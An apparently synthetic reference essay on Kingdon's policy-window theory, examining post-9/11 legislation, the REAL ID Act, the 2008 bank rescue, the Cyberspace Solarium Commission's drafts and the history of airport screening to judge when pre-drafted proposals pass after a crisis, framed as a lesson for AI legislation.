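# Ready-made proposals and policy windows: the post-9/11 laws and what they suggest for AI legislation

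## How a crisis opens a policy window

A policy window is a short period in which a legislature can enact a proposal that it could not enact before or after. The term comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who tried to explain in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* why the United States government takes up some issues and ignores others. According to a passage quoted in Hudson's *Policy Windows*, Kingdon had rocket launches in mind, where a mission that misses its window has to wait until the alignment is right again.

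The laws that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 are a standard case of a crisis opening a policy window. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, and within ten weeks Congress had passed major laws on surveillance and airport security. Much of the content of those laws was years old. In *The World Changed Today*, Birkland (2004) concluded that the attacks opened the window but that the resulting policies rested largely on existing ideas. Whether a comparable crisis could do the same for AI legislation depends on what a policy window is and what has to exist before it opens.

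### Answers in search of a question

Kingdon started from a paper about how universities make decisions. *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes "organised anarchies", organisations whose members hold inconsistent goals, do not really understand how their own organisation works, and drift in and out of its decisions. It argues that problems, solutions, participants and occasions for choice each turn up at their own pace in such organisations, so decisions often do not follow the textbook sequence of finding a problem, listing the options, weighing them and choosing. The paper compares an occasion for choice to a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they have with them, and the outcome depends a good deal on what else is in the can at the time.

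For legislation, the most important part of "A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" is its discussion of solutions. The paper calls a solution "somebody's product". Someone builds computers first and then looks for payroll offices in trouble, rather than inventing the computer because a firm's payroll office needs it.

Cohen and colleagues also wrote a computer simulation with ten choices, ten decision makers and twenty problems over twenty periods. Making a choice takes as much energy as all the problems attached to it require together. In the middle setting, each problem requires 2.2 units, so a choice with three problems requires 6.6. The decision makers together supply 5.5 units per period, but only 60% of that, or 3.3 units, is effective. Settling the choice would therefore take everyone's full attention for two periods. If two of the three problems move to another choice, the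 requirement falls to 2.2 units, and one period is more than enough. The organisation then makes its decision without having solved the two problems that moved.

The simulation does not test the claim Kingdon needed, that people can hold on to a solution for years until a suitable problem arrives. That claim comes from the verbal part of the paper. The simulation represents solutions only as that 60%, a rate at which effort turns into results, and never matches a particular solution to a particular problem.

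### Three streams and a ferry

Kingdon applied the idea to the federal government, drawing on interviews with people who worked on health care and transportation. His version has three largely separate streams. Suppose a coastal state has a few dozen passenger ferries, and an engineer there has designed an alarm that sounds when water enters a hull. She made it for cargo ships, whose owners did not want it, and she now wants a law requiring one on every ferry.

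The problem stream consists of the conditions that officials regard as problems. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, list three ways a condition can enter it. Indicators are statistics, such as the yearly number of leaking hulls. Feedback is what officials learn from existing programmes, such as a report from state inspectors that crews ignore the current rule on pumps. Kingdon thought that these two often fail to get anyone's attention, and that a problem needs "a little push". The third way, a focusing event, provides that push. In the example, a ferry sinks and 31 people drown.

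The policy stream is the stock of solutions in circulation. Kingdon compared it to the primeval soup of early biology, where molecules float about, collide and combine. Workable and affordable proposals last longer in it than others. The University of Utah's *Garbage Can* reproduces a passage that calls the long process by which ideas become acceptable "softening up". People float an idea, introduce a bill, make speeches, amend the draft in response to reactions and float it again. The engineer's first bill also covers fishing boats, and the fishermen defeat it. Her second version exempts them, and her third gives ferry operators three years to comply. By now the committee's staff have heard of hull alarms so often that nobody finds the idea strange, but no version has passed.

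Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) describes the politics stream as made up of elections, interest groups and changes in public mood. For years the state had a governor who owed his office to the ferry operators, but he has just lost an election. Neither the leaking hulls nor the engineer had anything to do with his defeat. This independence is roughly what Kingdon meant by separate streams.

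The engineer is a policy entrepreneur, a person or body that works on a proposal over time and waits for the chance to attach it to a problem. Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success* quotes Kingdon as saying that such people "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". Two days after the sinking, the engineer is in the committee room with her third draft, explaining that an alarm would have given the crew twenty minutes. This is called coupling, which means joining a solution to a problem when politics permits action.

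Suppose investigators find six months later that the ferry sank because the crew had overloaded it. The alarm law may already be in force. Coupling requires a link between event and solution that people find plausible at the time, and that link may be wrong. Birkland observes that advocates regularly present an event as proof of a policy failure and claim that their proposal would have prevented the event or reduced its harm. Some of them are right, but a proposal's adoption after a disaster is poor evidence that it addressed the cause.

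The example also shows the asymmetry on which most of the theory rests, which Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) describe as a contrast between fast agenda setting and the slow production of solutions. Attention can shift in a day, but the engineer's three drafts took years. If she had started the morning after the sinking, she would have had only the first draft, which the fishermen opposed. A policy analyst quoted by Kingdon, in a passage that Crossley (2022) uses as an epigraph in *The opening of a policy window*, compared advocates to surfers, who will miss the big wave if they aren't ready to paddle when it comes. Power to Persuade points out that this comparison also implies that the sea matters more than anything the surfers do.

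### Which events count

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely to cover crises and disasters, symbols that catch on (the CAT scanner, for example, came to stand for the rising cost of medicine), and policymakers' personal experiences. In a 1997 book, Birkland narrowed the term so that researchers could measure such events. His definition of a potential focusing event, which DeLeo and colleagues reproduce, has five conditions. The attacks of 11 September meet all five, though some less clearly than others.

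The event must be sudden. The attacks took one morning.

A crisis must be relatively rare to open a policy window. Terrorists had attacked Americans before September 11, abroad and at home, but the size and method of that day's attack were new to the public. Specialists in aviation security had already thought about hijackers rushing a cockpit.

People must be able to reasonably describe the event as harmful, or as a sign of possible greater harm to come. The deaths on September 11 were enough to meet this condition. The anthrax letters that arrived within weeks strengthened the impression that greater harm might follow, because two attacks close together look more like a trend than one does.

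The harm, actual or possible, must be concentrated on a definable place or community of interest. The 9/11 planes crashed at three sites, in New York, Virginia and Pennsylvania, and civil aviation was an obvious community of interest. Much of the attention an event gets comes from this concentration. Warnement (2015), in *Defining, Explaining and Testing the Role of Focusing Events in Policy Change*, gives Kingdon's reasoning that a plane crash that kills 200 people gets more notice than 200 car accidents.

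Finally, policymakers and the public must learn of the event at virtually the same time, as they did on 11 September, when both watched it on television. Officials then have no time to settle on an account of what happened before the public learns of it.

An event can fail Birkland's test and still take over the agenda, as Covid-19 did. DeLeo and colleagues argue that the pandemic was neither sudden nor unexpected to experts, and that it was not confined to a place. They counted mentions of infectious diseases in the *New York Times* and in the *Congressional Record*, the record of debates in Congress, from 1995 to 2020, and found that Covid-19 had a profound effect on both. They also concede that the line between a focusing event and a fast-moving indicator is blurred. Swine influenza in 2009 and Ebola in 2014 escalated within months and reached the agenda much as a sudden disaster would.

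The definition includes the word "potential" because nobody can know beforehand how much attention a qualifying event will draw or whether anything will follow from it.

### Reaching the agenda and becoming law

As Mukherjee and Howlett (2015) note in *Who Is a Stream?*, Kingdon's framework was mainly an account of how issues come to officials' attention. Others later stretched it to cover policymaking as a whole. The two uses are easy to confuse because people speak of a window opening in both. An agenda window gets a proposal a hearing, but the proposal still needs votes in both chambers and a president's signature.

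There is fairly good evidence for the first step. *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) found that most of the natural disasters and industrial accidents it covered changed which issues dominated their field. The evidence for the second step is mixed. As an example of success, DeLeo and colleagues cite the 1989 *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. But they also cite research by Kristin O'Donovan suggesting that a single event tends not to open a window, and that windows open after experience with a problem has built up over several events.

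The standard example of a crisis failing to open a policy window is gun control after school shootings. Birkland (2019), in *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, reexamines the aftermath of the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, in which two students killed thirteen people. Journalists and members of Congress blamed guns, violent entertainment, lax parents and poorly funded schools. Congress then acted on harsher criminal penalties and money for school security and violence prevention. The First Amendment made entertainment hard to regulate, Congress does not run schools, and the National Rifle Association stood in the way of gun control. Gun control had plenty of drafted bills and committed entrepreneurs, but it lacked a favorable politics stream, and the shooting did not create one.

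Opponents of a proposal also understand how policy windows work. Birkland describes the period after an event as a contest over time, in which supporters of change press for action while the public is still alarmed. Opponents have the easier task, because they only need to hold out until the public begins to notice what action would cost. The economist Anthony Downs described this decline in public interest in 1972 as part of what he called the issue-attention cycle. In the ferry state, the operators' best strategy is to express sorrow and ask for a thorough study, which would delay action.

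A focusing event does not necessarily narrow the discussion. Birkland had assumed in his earlier work that a disaster reveals a cause and the debate then closes in on a remedy, but by 2019 he thought this at best incomplete. After 11 September, the obvious failures were that men carried weapons past a checkpoint and then got through a cockpit door. Congress dealt with both, but the attacks also created an opening for a much wider set of aviation security proposals, most of them already familiar to specialists. In criminal law, the remedies were even less closely tied to the attacks, and Birkland regards the USA PATRIOT Act as a textbook piece of entrepreneurial policymaking. A crisis can therefore help people who have a proposal ready, even if it fits the event fairly loosely, but it will not necessarily lead a legislature to the right answer.

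### Prediction and hindsight

Scholars have often applied Kingdon's framework but have done little to test it. His book influenced later theories of policymaking, including punctuated equilibrium, in which long periods of stability alternate with sudden change. It also prompted many empirical studies, most of which engage only superficially with the wider theory. This is probably because the framework is so easy to apply. Almost any law looks, in hindsight, like the result of a problem, a solution and a political opening coming together. Howlett, McConnell and Perl warn in *Kingdon à la Carte* that metaphors such as streams and windows can be mistaken for a model, with the result that nobody develops a theory that could be proved false.

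Birkland calls his own theory of focusing events "entirely retrodictive", meaning that it explains outcomes once they are known. Later in the same paper he suggests that someone who knows enough about an event and the policy community around it could probably predict what will follow. The two remarks are compatible only if the predictions are loose, as his are. He expects a burst of competing explanations and proposals in the first days, only a fraction of which will get far, and he expects the range under discussion to shrink over time. He offers these predictions partly as hypotheses for future research. An advocate couldn't use them to tell which bill will pass, or whether a particular disaster will open a window at all.

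Explaining a law's passage by an open policy window is circular if the only sign of the window is that the law passed. Researchers can avoid this by measuring attention and the readiness of proposals separately. They can gauge attention by counting hearings, speeches and news stories, as DeLeo and colleagues did, and readiness from documents that predate the event, such as bills, committee reports and the recommendations of earlier commissions. They can then check whether proposals that were ready before 11 September did better afterwards than those that were not.

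Even then, the sample is skewed toward windows that were used. Cairney and Zahariadis write that many windows open but most close before anyone can exploit them. Unused windows leave little for historians to find. Birkland admits a similar bias in his own field, where scholars tend to study areas prone to disaster. Anyone who reasons from the famous successes alone will overrate what preparation can do. The defensible version of the theory is only that a crisis raises the chance of enactment for a limited time, and that a proposal that already exists is better placed to use that time than one that still has to be drafted.

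### The main laws of 2001 to 2005

Four of the laws below date from the first ten weeks, before any official inquiry had established in detail how the attacks succeeded. The commission that investigated them was not created until November 2002 and did not publish its report until July 2004. Birkland looks for the effects of an event in the two years after it, which would leave out the last two laws on the list. The intelligence law of December 2004 came five months after the commission's report, so the report is better seen as a separate push for legislation after the initial shock. President George W. Bush signed all twelve laws on the dates given.

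- 18 September 2001: the Authorization for Use of Military Force allowed the president to use force against those responsible for the attacks.
- 22 September 2001: the Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act gave airlines financial aid and set up a compensation fund for victims.
- 26 October 2001: the USA PATRIOT Act widened powers of surveillance and investigation.
- 19 November 2001: the Aviation and Transportation Security Act created the Transportation Security Administration and made it responsible for airport screening.
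- 14 May 2002: the Enhanced Border Security and Visa Entry Reform Act tightened visa checks and the monitoring of foreign students.
- 12 June 2002: the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act strengthened controls on dangerous pathogens.
- 25 November 2002: the Homeland Security Act combined all or part of 22 agencies into a new department.
- 25 November 2002: the Maritime Transportation Security Act required security plans for ports and ships.
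- 26 November 2002: the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act committed the government to share insurers' losses from terrorism.
- 27 November 2002: the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2003 established the 9/11 Commission.
- 17 December 2004: the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act created the post of Director of National Intelligence.
- 11 May 2005: the REAL ID Act, part of an emergency spending law, set federal standards for state driving licences.

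## What makes a proposal ready to enact

A proposal is shelf-ready if its backers have developed it enough before a crisis that a legislature can enact it during the crisis with little new drafting. A report calling for stronger checks on identity documents does not qualify, because someone still has to decide which documents the rules cover, who does the checking, who pays, and what happens to a state that refuses. Legislators tend to fight hardest over these points. A bill that settles them, even badly, can go to a vote within days. The bill is still shelf-ready if Congress amends it, as it usually does, provided somebody made the main choices before the crisis.

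### From survival to enactment

Kingdon listed what a proposal needs to survive in the policy stream. It must be technically feasible, meaning that someone has worked out how it would operate. It must also fit prevailing values and have a tolerable cost, and its backers need some reason to expect that the public and elected politicians will accept it. Training material from Cochrane, a network that reviews medical research, shortens the list by grouping cost and politics as anticipated constraints.

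A national identity card, for example, is feasible, since many countries have one, but in the United States people on both the left and the right oppose it. Federal standards for state driving licences were easier to defend, because the states already issued licences and most adults already carried one. According to WBHM's *Twenty years later, the REAL ID deadline is here*, the REAL ID Act of 2005 worked through the states to avoid the controversy over a national card. Cost remained the weak point of this version.

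A proposal can meet all of Kingdon's criteria and still circulate for decades. The Brookings paper on why some ideas become law and others do not keeps feasibility, values and cost as criteria for judging a solution. It assesses political acceptance separately, by whether a leader will champion the proposal, whether the proposal suits the public mood and how well organised its opponents are. It also includes the capacity to implement a policy, which is important to the discussion below.

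The paper also reviews research that splits coupling into two stages. In a scheme by Nicole Herweg and colleagues, an agenda window produces a proposal, followed by a decision window in which party numbers and veto powers count for much more. In Camilla Bakken Øvald's 2024 revision, the agenda window often produces only a commitment, such as a promise to do something about licences, and the content remains open. If the commitment is fully worked out, mostly politics remains to be settled, but if it is vague, newcomers can also reopen the problem and the solution. This is probably the best theoretical argument for having a text ready, because a ready text leaves less to reopen while the window is closing.

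But a text alone does not get a proposal through the decision stage. Brookings cites Mexico, where more than 100 initiatives and amendments to strengthen the tobacco control law failed between 2008 and 2020. The government had close ties to the tobacco industry. Meanwhile, advocates ran national surveys, tested smoke-free rules and learned which arguments worked on which politicians. The 2018 election brought in a president with a legislative majority, and the reform passed in 2022. Brookings presents this as a success for patient preparation, which seems fair. But both of the cases it describes in detail ended in adoption, so they don't show how often equally patient advocates fail.

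### The readiness test

The readiness test is this reference's own tool, built from Kingdon's criteria and the Brookings additions. It consists of five questions about a proposal.

1. **Text.** Does a bill exist that states who must do what, who enforces it and what the penalty is?
2. **Legislative record.** Has the proposal had a hearing, a committee vote or a floor vote?
3. **Capacity.** Do an agency, technical standards and money exist to carry it out?
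4. **Placed sponsor.** Does its sponsor hold a post that controls drafting or scheduling, such as a committee chair or a place in the party leadership?
5. **Fit with the event.** Does it answer the failure that the event exposed?

An outsider can use the questions about text and capacity to look up evidence of a proposal's feasibility and cost. The legislative record serves as a proxy for values and acceptance. A recorded vote is better evidence than an advocate's belief that the proposal is popular, though a vote from ten years ago may be a poor guide to the current Congress. Fit comes from Kingdon's idea of coupling rather than his list of criteria, and before the event happens, people can judge it only against an imagined one. An outsider can answer the other four questions from documents that predate the event.

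The test gives a profile of each bill instead of a total score, because a bill with complete text and no sponsor could get the same total as one with a powerful sponsor and no text. By design, the test does not cover the public mood or the strength of the opposition. Gun control after Columbine would have done well on several of the questions, but it failed. Nobody has checked the test against a large sample of bills, so for now it can be used to compare proposals but not to estimate their odds of passage.

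### The REAL ID Act

*A Quiet Revolution or a Flashy Blip?* (Ni and Ho, 2008) uses Kingdon's framework to explain how Congress passed the REAL ID Act after decades of stalemate over identity documents. It covers the development of the reform ideas, the policy window and change of mood that followed the attacks, and the Bush administration's legislative tactics. The act bars federal agencies from accepting state licences that fall short of federal standards for purposes such as boarding a commercial aircraft or entering a nuclear power plant. The standards include specified personal data and a machine-readable zone on each card, according to NYCLU, the New York branch of the American Civil Liberties Union. Most of the act's other provisions deal with immigration, including tougher rules for asylum seekers.

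By 2005, the proposal for federal driver's licence standards had already appeared in two laws and a commission report. In 1996 Congress told federal agencies to stop accepting licences that did not meet federal standards, but it repealed the provision in 1999, before it took effect. The 9/11 Commission recommended federal standards in its 2004 report, and the intelligence law of December 2004 included a milder version that gave the states a part in writing the rules. The REAL ID Act replaced that version within five months.

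James Sensenbrenner, who sponsored the REAL ID Act, chaired the House Judiciary Committee and so controlled both the drafting and the committee's calendar. The House passed his bill in February 2005, and the Senate held no hearings on it. House leaders attached it to an emergency spending bill for the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan and for tsunami relief. This was a must-pass bill, one that Congress is expected to pass and to which members attach other measures. Senators would have had to vote against money for troops in order to vote against the driver's licence rules.

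The provisions were only partly relevant to the attacks. Most of the hijackers had obtained American licences or identity cards, some by fraud, so the Commission had reason to raise the subject. But a hijacker can also board with a passport, and the asylum provisions did not address how the hijackers had entered the country, since all nineteen had come on visas.

The REAL ID Act was weakest by far on capacity. It gave the states three years to comply. The Migration Policy Institute's *Documentation Provisions of the Real ID Act* reports estimates of the states' costs ranging from $100 million to $13 billion, which suggests that nobody knew what the law required in practice. State officials complained that the federal government had given them too little money and technical guidance. WBHM cites a researcher's estimate that about half the states resisted at first. The federal government repeatedly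 postponed the deadline, and enforcement at airports began only in May 2025, twenty years after President Bush signed the law.

Congress enacted the law without a good answer on whether the government had the capacity to carry it out, but that weakness was a major reason the law was slow to work. Advocates might ignore capacity if they care only about passage, but not if they want the policy to work within a few years of the crisis.

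The timing also somewhat weakens Ni and Ho's use of Kingdon. The act became law three years and eight months after the attacks, so the Commission's report and Sensenbrenner's must-pass bill may explain its passage better than the mood of 2001 does. Ni and Ho are unsure how permanent such reforms are. In a piece published by AEI, a free-market think tank in Washington, a critic argues that this one has lasted despite its results because legislators fear being blamed for the next attack if they vote for repeal, and do not feel the billions already spent as a loss.

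### Age, popularity and merit

Age helps a proposal if its backers have used the years to draft, amend and find allies. An idea that has merely been around for decades still needs all of that work, and it may have gained opponents in the meantime. Reform of American identity documents, for example, had been discussed long before 2001, but much of that discussion was about a national card that no Congress would accept.

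A ready proposal isn't necessarily a good one either. *Mixed Messages & Bounded Rationality* examined decisions by immigration judges before and after the REAL ID Act, whose sponsors wanted to make asylum harder to get. Grants of asylum increased. According to the study, the act gave judges more discretion with only vague limits, so they looked to the federal appeals courts for guidance. The asylum provisions had a complete text and a powerful sponsor but had the opposite of their intended effect. A Senate hearing might have exposed the vagueness, although that is a guess.

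A proposal's readiness is also separate from its popularity. A majority of the public can want something for which nobody has written a bill. Congress can also pass an unpopular bill, such as the 2008 bank rescue, which advocates of crisis planning cite as an example of a text written in advance.

### The Treasury's plan for the banks

gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*, a newsletter post about AI advocacy, claims that the Treasury had drafted a three-page proposal months before the 2008 financial crisis and that the rescue law was built largely around it. Officials who worked on the rescue tell a different story. There was a document from the spring of 2008 and there was a three-page bill, but they were not the same thing.

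The spring document was a memo that Swagel, then a senior economist at the Treasury, wrote with his colleague Neel Kashkari after the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed in March (Swagel 2009). American banks held large amounts of mortgage-related securities that they could not sell at a reasonable price, and the memo listed four responses. The government could buy the securities, insure them, buy shares in the banks, or refinance risky mortgages to make the securities safer. Swagel and Kashkari expected losses of about $250 billion and had in mind a $500 billion fund. The memo went through more than a dozen versions. Bank Director's *Break the Glass* compares the plan to a fire alarm behind glass and reports that Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson took the two men to see Ben Bernanke, the chairman of the Federal Reserve, in April.

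All four options needed an act of Congress, and Swagel thought there was no prospect of getting one while the economy was still growing. Jester, Nason and Norton, who also worked on the rescue at the Treasury, add in *Bank Capital, Phase 1* (2018) that if Paulson asked Congress for emergency powers, a refusal might itself set off the collapse he wanted to prevent. The usual advice to get people used to a proposal through bills and hearings doesn't work for a plan that becomes dangerous once people hear about it.

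The investment bank Lehman Brothers failed on 15 September. Five days later the Treasury sent Congress a three-page request for $700 billion to buy mortgage-related assets. Swagel says the Treasury meant it as a starting point for negotiation, but he came to see its brevity as a mistake in communication. One section, which would have prevented any court from reviewing the secretary's decisions, caused an uproar. Congress wrote a much longer bill that included a special inspector general and an oversight panel. The House rejected it on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the S&P 500 share index fell almost 9% that day. The House passed an amended bill on 3 October by 263 to 171.

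The rescue was not shelf-ready under the definition above, because before September it had no bill text and no legislative record. It did have a well-placed sponsor and a small group of officials who had already argued through the choices, and that was enough to turn a first draft into a signed law in thirteen days. The case counts against any claim that a proposal must have its text in advance. It supports a weaker claim, that people who have done the thinking can write the text quickly if they work in the right department and Congress believes that delay will be disastrous. An outside advocate is rarely in that position, and gabsherm concedes that the legislation in all of the post's examples came out of relationships inside government.

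The plan also suited the crisis poorly at first. Paulson had told Congress that the Treasury would buy bad assets, but the banks held more than 20,000 different mortgage-backed securities, and advisers warned that even a small trial auction would probably have to wait until December. Jester and colleagues also calculated that each dollar of new capital would let a bank lend $8 to $12, compared with the single dollar of assets it would buy under the original plan. Within days of the law's passage, the Treasury decided to buy shares in the banks, another option from the spring memo, and announced a $250 billion programme on 14 October.

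The law allowed this because its definition of troubled assets included any other financial instrument that the secretary judged necessary for market stability. Some of the officials had doubted the asset plan from the start and wanted the broad wording. The wording saved the programme, but it also let the administration do something quite different from what it had described to Congress, which is a drawback of drafting in a hurry and leaving room to change course.

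### The Solarium Commission and cyber incident reporting

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission took nearly the opposite approach. Congress created it in the defence authorisation for 2019 to recommend a strategy against serious cyberattacks. CNAS's *The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's Mandate to Fix Congressional Oversight* (2020) names its co-chairs as Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher. According to Brumfield (2020), the Commission had four members of Congress, four senior officials and six outside experts. Some of the people who wrote the recommendations could therefore introduce them as bills.

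The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's March 2020 report made 82 recommendations, and four months later the staff turned many of them into draft bills. The commission's *Legislative Proposals* (2020) contains 54 drafts, including one for a national cyber incident reporting law, and the staff sent the collection to the relevant committees in both chambers. The commissioners did not edit or approve the drafts, but they did promote the recommendations. King, Gallagher and Inglis told a Senate committee that commissioners had already testified to Congress five times, and the House Committee on Homeland Security held a hearing on the recommendations in July 2020.

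In December 2020 the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, in which Russian intelligence had hidden malicious code in updates to widely used network software. The government found out largely because FireEye, a private security company, discovered that it had been a victim and chose to say so, though no general federal law required it to. An incident reporting law fit that problem closely, and Congress passed one in March 2022 as part of a large spending bill. It requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, but only once the agency has written the detailed rules, which the law gave it up to three and a half years to do.

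Of the three laws, this one appears to fit the readiness test best, but gabsherm's claim that it drew heavily on the Commission's work needs some care. The July 2020 collection proves that a draft existed five months before SolarWinds, but not that Congress copied from it. Congress had fifteen months to write its own version, and rival bills in 2021 disagreed about whether companies should have 24 or 72 hours to report, so the law took more than a little new drafting. The Commission had probably done the most to make the idea familiar and to give the committees something to debate.

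The other proposals in the same collection of drafts had the same authors and the same well-placed supporters, but many have not become law. The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *Model Legislative Text*, a later list, shows eighteen proposals from the 2020 report as still to be enacted, each with a bill attached. One is a national data breach law, which would make companies disclose the theft of personal data. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called the Commission's work a commendable starting point but noted that a breach law alone would do little about attacks on systems that hold no customer data. SolarWinds was mainly an espionage operation against government agencies and companies, so breach notification suited it less well than incident reporting did. That may not be the only reason the breach law has not passed, since it would also displace many state laws.

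Most of the Commission's success did not depend on a crisis either. The gabsherm post estimates that the government carried out roughly 80% of the recommendations over five years. FCW (2020), a federal technology magazine, reported in August 2020 that nearly two dozen of them were already in the House version of the annual defence bill, months before the SolarWinds hack became public. Because that bill must pass every year, it gives drafters a regular chance to enact proposals they have prepared for a crisis.

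The Commission's proposal for new House and Senate committees on cybersecurity shows that a finished text can achieve little without the right sponsor. The draft Senate resolution specifies the number of members, the rules for subpoenas and even how the chair and vice chair would divide the staff budget. It would also give the new committee exclusive control over cybersecurity legislation, which several existing committees now share. The chairs of those existing committees would have to support a loss of their own power, and Congress has created neither new committee.

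## Airport screening: ideas built up over earlier attacks

President Bush signed the Aviation and Transportation Security Act on 19 November 2001, 69 days after the attacks. It made airport screeners federal employees, set standards and background checks for them, required airports to check all hold baggage, strengthened cockpit doors and expanded the air marshal service. The baggage rules, background checks and screener standards were largely based on existing proposals. The federal workforce, the best-known part of the law, mostly was not, although people often describe the whole package that way.

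### Lockerbie and TWA 800

A suitcase bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, in December 1988, killing 270 people. A year later the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, still found "fundamental deficiencies" in American airline security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Airline Security Still Lax, GAO Charges*. President George H. W. Bush had appointed a commission to study the bombing, and its members included two senators and two representatives (President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism, 1990, covering letter). The commission reported in May 1990, and Congress passed the Aviation Security Improvement Act six months later. An official list, *Recommendations of the President's Commission on Aviation Security and Terrorism*, matches the commission's proposals to sections of the act.

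TWA Flight 800 exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996, killing 230 people. A few hours earlier, advisers to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which then regulated airline security, had set up a working group to revise the security rules for domestic flights. The FAA's *Study and Report to Congress on Civil Aviation Security Responsibilities and Funding* (1998) describes the crash as speeding up a process already under way. President Clinton appointed a commission under Vice President Al Gore, which made twenty security recommendations by early September. On 9 October, twelve weeks after the crash, Clinton signed a law that adopted several of them. The commission's final report of February 1997 contained 53 recommendations on safety and security, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tougher Security, Safety Rules for Airlines Proposed*.

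As FlightGlobal points out, the belief that a bomb had destroyed Flight 800 turned out to be wrong. As with the ferry alarm, the new law was in force before anyone had established the cause.

These two disasters also determined which proposals experts worked on. The Congressional Research Service's *Selected Aviation Security Legislation in the Aftermath of the September 11 Attack* notes that security efforts since the late 1980s had concentrated on intercepting explosives at the airport. By 2001, experts had prepared a great deal of material on bombs but much less on hijackers.

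### Standards for private screeners

Airlines had been responsible for screening passengers since the early 1970s, and most hired contractors to do it. By the late 1990s, about 18,000 screeners worked for about 100 companies and airlines. Senator Ernest Hollings put their average pay in 1996 at $10,000 to $15,000 a year, and annual staff turnover reached 400% at the worst airports. Noel Koch, a former Pentagon official, had warned a House subcommittee in 1989 that minimum-wage staff with little training would perform poorly even with a million-dollar machine.

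Both commissions asked for better training. After the 1990 act, the FAA set standards for hiring and training screeners, but Victoria Cummock, a member of the Gore Commission, called them totally inadequate. She wanted 80 hours of classroom and laboratory instruction followed by 40 hours on the job, and she wrote a dissent because she thought the commission's recommendation on training was too weak. The commission did recommend uniform national standards for screening companies and their employees. Congress adopted this in section 302 of the 1996 law, which required the FAA to certify the companies.

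This proposal met little opposition. GAO's *Aviation Security* (1999) reports that most of the airlines, airports and screening companies that commented on the FAA's first notice supported a national standard. Technical problems delayed it. The FAA did not want to certify companies until it could measure how well their screeners performed, so it developed Threat Image Projection, software that inserts pictures of guns and bombs into the X-ray images of bags and records whether the screener notices. One manufacturer was slow to get its equipment working, and then the software could not produce enough identification numbers for all the screeners.

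The FAA had published its first notice in March 1997. It withdrew that notice in May 1998 and published another in January 2000. The expected date of the final rule slipped from about March 1999 to March 2000, and then to the end of 2000. In November 2000 Congress passed another law, the Airport Security Improvement Act, which set a deadline of 31 May 2001. The FAA also missed that deadline, and did not have the rule ready to issue until September 2001.

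So a nearly finished system of federal standards already existed, with a statute behind it and a way to test compliance. But it was designed for private companies. The FAA told GAO that it lacked the legal authority even to certify individual screeners, let alone employ them.

Background checks had a similar history. According to *Airline Insecurity* (Yeoman, 2002), the 1990 commission learned that some of the baggage clerks working for Flight 103 had criminal records, and it recommended FBI checks on everyone who worked at an airport. The FAA instead required an FBI check only if an applicant's work history raised a doubt, such as an unexplained gap of a year or more. The 2000 law extended the checks to new screeners, starting at the largest airports. In March 2001 the Department of Transportation's inspector general found that airports and airlines often failed to carry out the checks that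 were already compulsory, so by then better enforcement was needed more than new rules.

### Baggage, air marshals and cockpit doors

The two main ideas for checked baggage were to match bags to passengers, removing any suitcase whose owner had not boarded, and to put every bag through a machine that detects explosives. Matching would probably have stopped the Lockerbie bomb, which travelled without a passenger, but it would not stop a bomber who was willing to die. The 1990 commission proposed matching, and the Gore Commission wanted airlines to keep better track of luggage and select some passengers for closer scrutiny. FlightGlobal reports that the government carried out almost all of the Gore recommendations on international flights.

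Domestic flights were harder. The FAA noted that connection times at hub airports had fallen to 25 minutes, which left little time to find and unload a suitcase. Detection machines were also expensive. Hollings cited an FAA estimate that up to 1,800 machines at 75 airports would cost as much as $2.2 billion. In 1996 Congress provided $144.2 million for all types of detection equipment. The airlines then made little use of the equipment they received. In March 2001 the inspector general found that baggage screeners were checking fewer bags in a day than the new machines could check in an hour.

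By 10 September 2001, machines for screening checked bags had been tested, their costs had been estimated, and there was a programme to buy them, but it lacked money and a deadline. Congress provided the money and gave airports 60 days to start checking every bag by machine, by hand, with dogs or by matching it to a passenger, and until the end of 2002 to put every bag through a machine. This was a well-developed response to the Lockerbie bombing. It had little to do with the September 11 attacks, since the hijackers did not use checked bags as weapons.

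Expanding the use of air marshals needed less preparation, because the FAA already employed some. The government had put armed agents on flights around 1970, at the height of a wave of hijackings. The FAA counts 134 domestic hijackings between 1961 and 1972. Hijackings became rare after passenger screening began, and the marshals lost their main purpose. On 11 September the FAA had 33 air marshals, none of them on domestic flights. Both chambers wanted many more. The act allowed marshals on every passenger flight, required them on high-risk flights, and made airlines give them free seats.

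Stronger cockpit doors were the closest thing in the act to a new idea. FAA rules already told crews to keep the door locked in flight, but flight attendants carried keys and a determined attacker could break the door down. Engineers had made it fairly weak so that air could pass through if part of the aircraft suddenly lost pressure, and so that rescuers could reach the pilots after a crash. Crews were also told to cooperate with hijackers. This made sense if the hijackers wanted to land somewhere, and the FAA wrote in 1998 that most crimes against aviation were the work of disturbed people, or of fugitives and would-be refugees who hijacked aircraft for transport.

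Birkland did see some innovation in cockpit security after the attacks. The lack of preparation hardly slowed it. Both bills required stronger doors and locks, Congress authorised $500 million for those and other changes to aircraft, and most airlines began reinforcing the doors without waiting for the law. The measure was easy to explain, threatened nobody's business and addressed exactly what had gone wrong. A proposal like that probably doesn't need years of softening up.

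### Who should employ the screeners

The idea that the federal government should run airport security dates from the hijackings of the late 1960s, and airlines were the first to lobby for it. They disliked having their own staff search customers, and in 1970 and 1971 they pressed for federal agents to do the work. In 1972 the government decided instead that airlines would provide the screeners and airports would provide the police.

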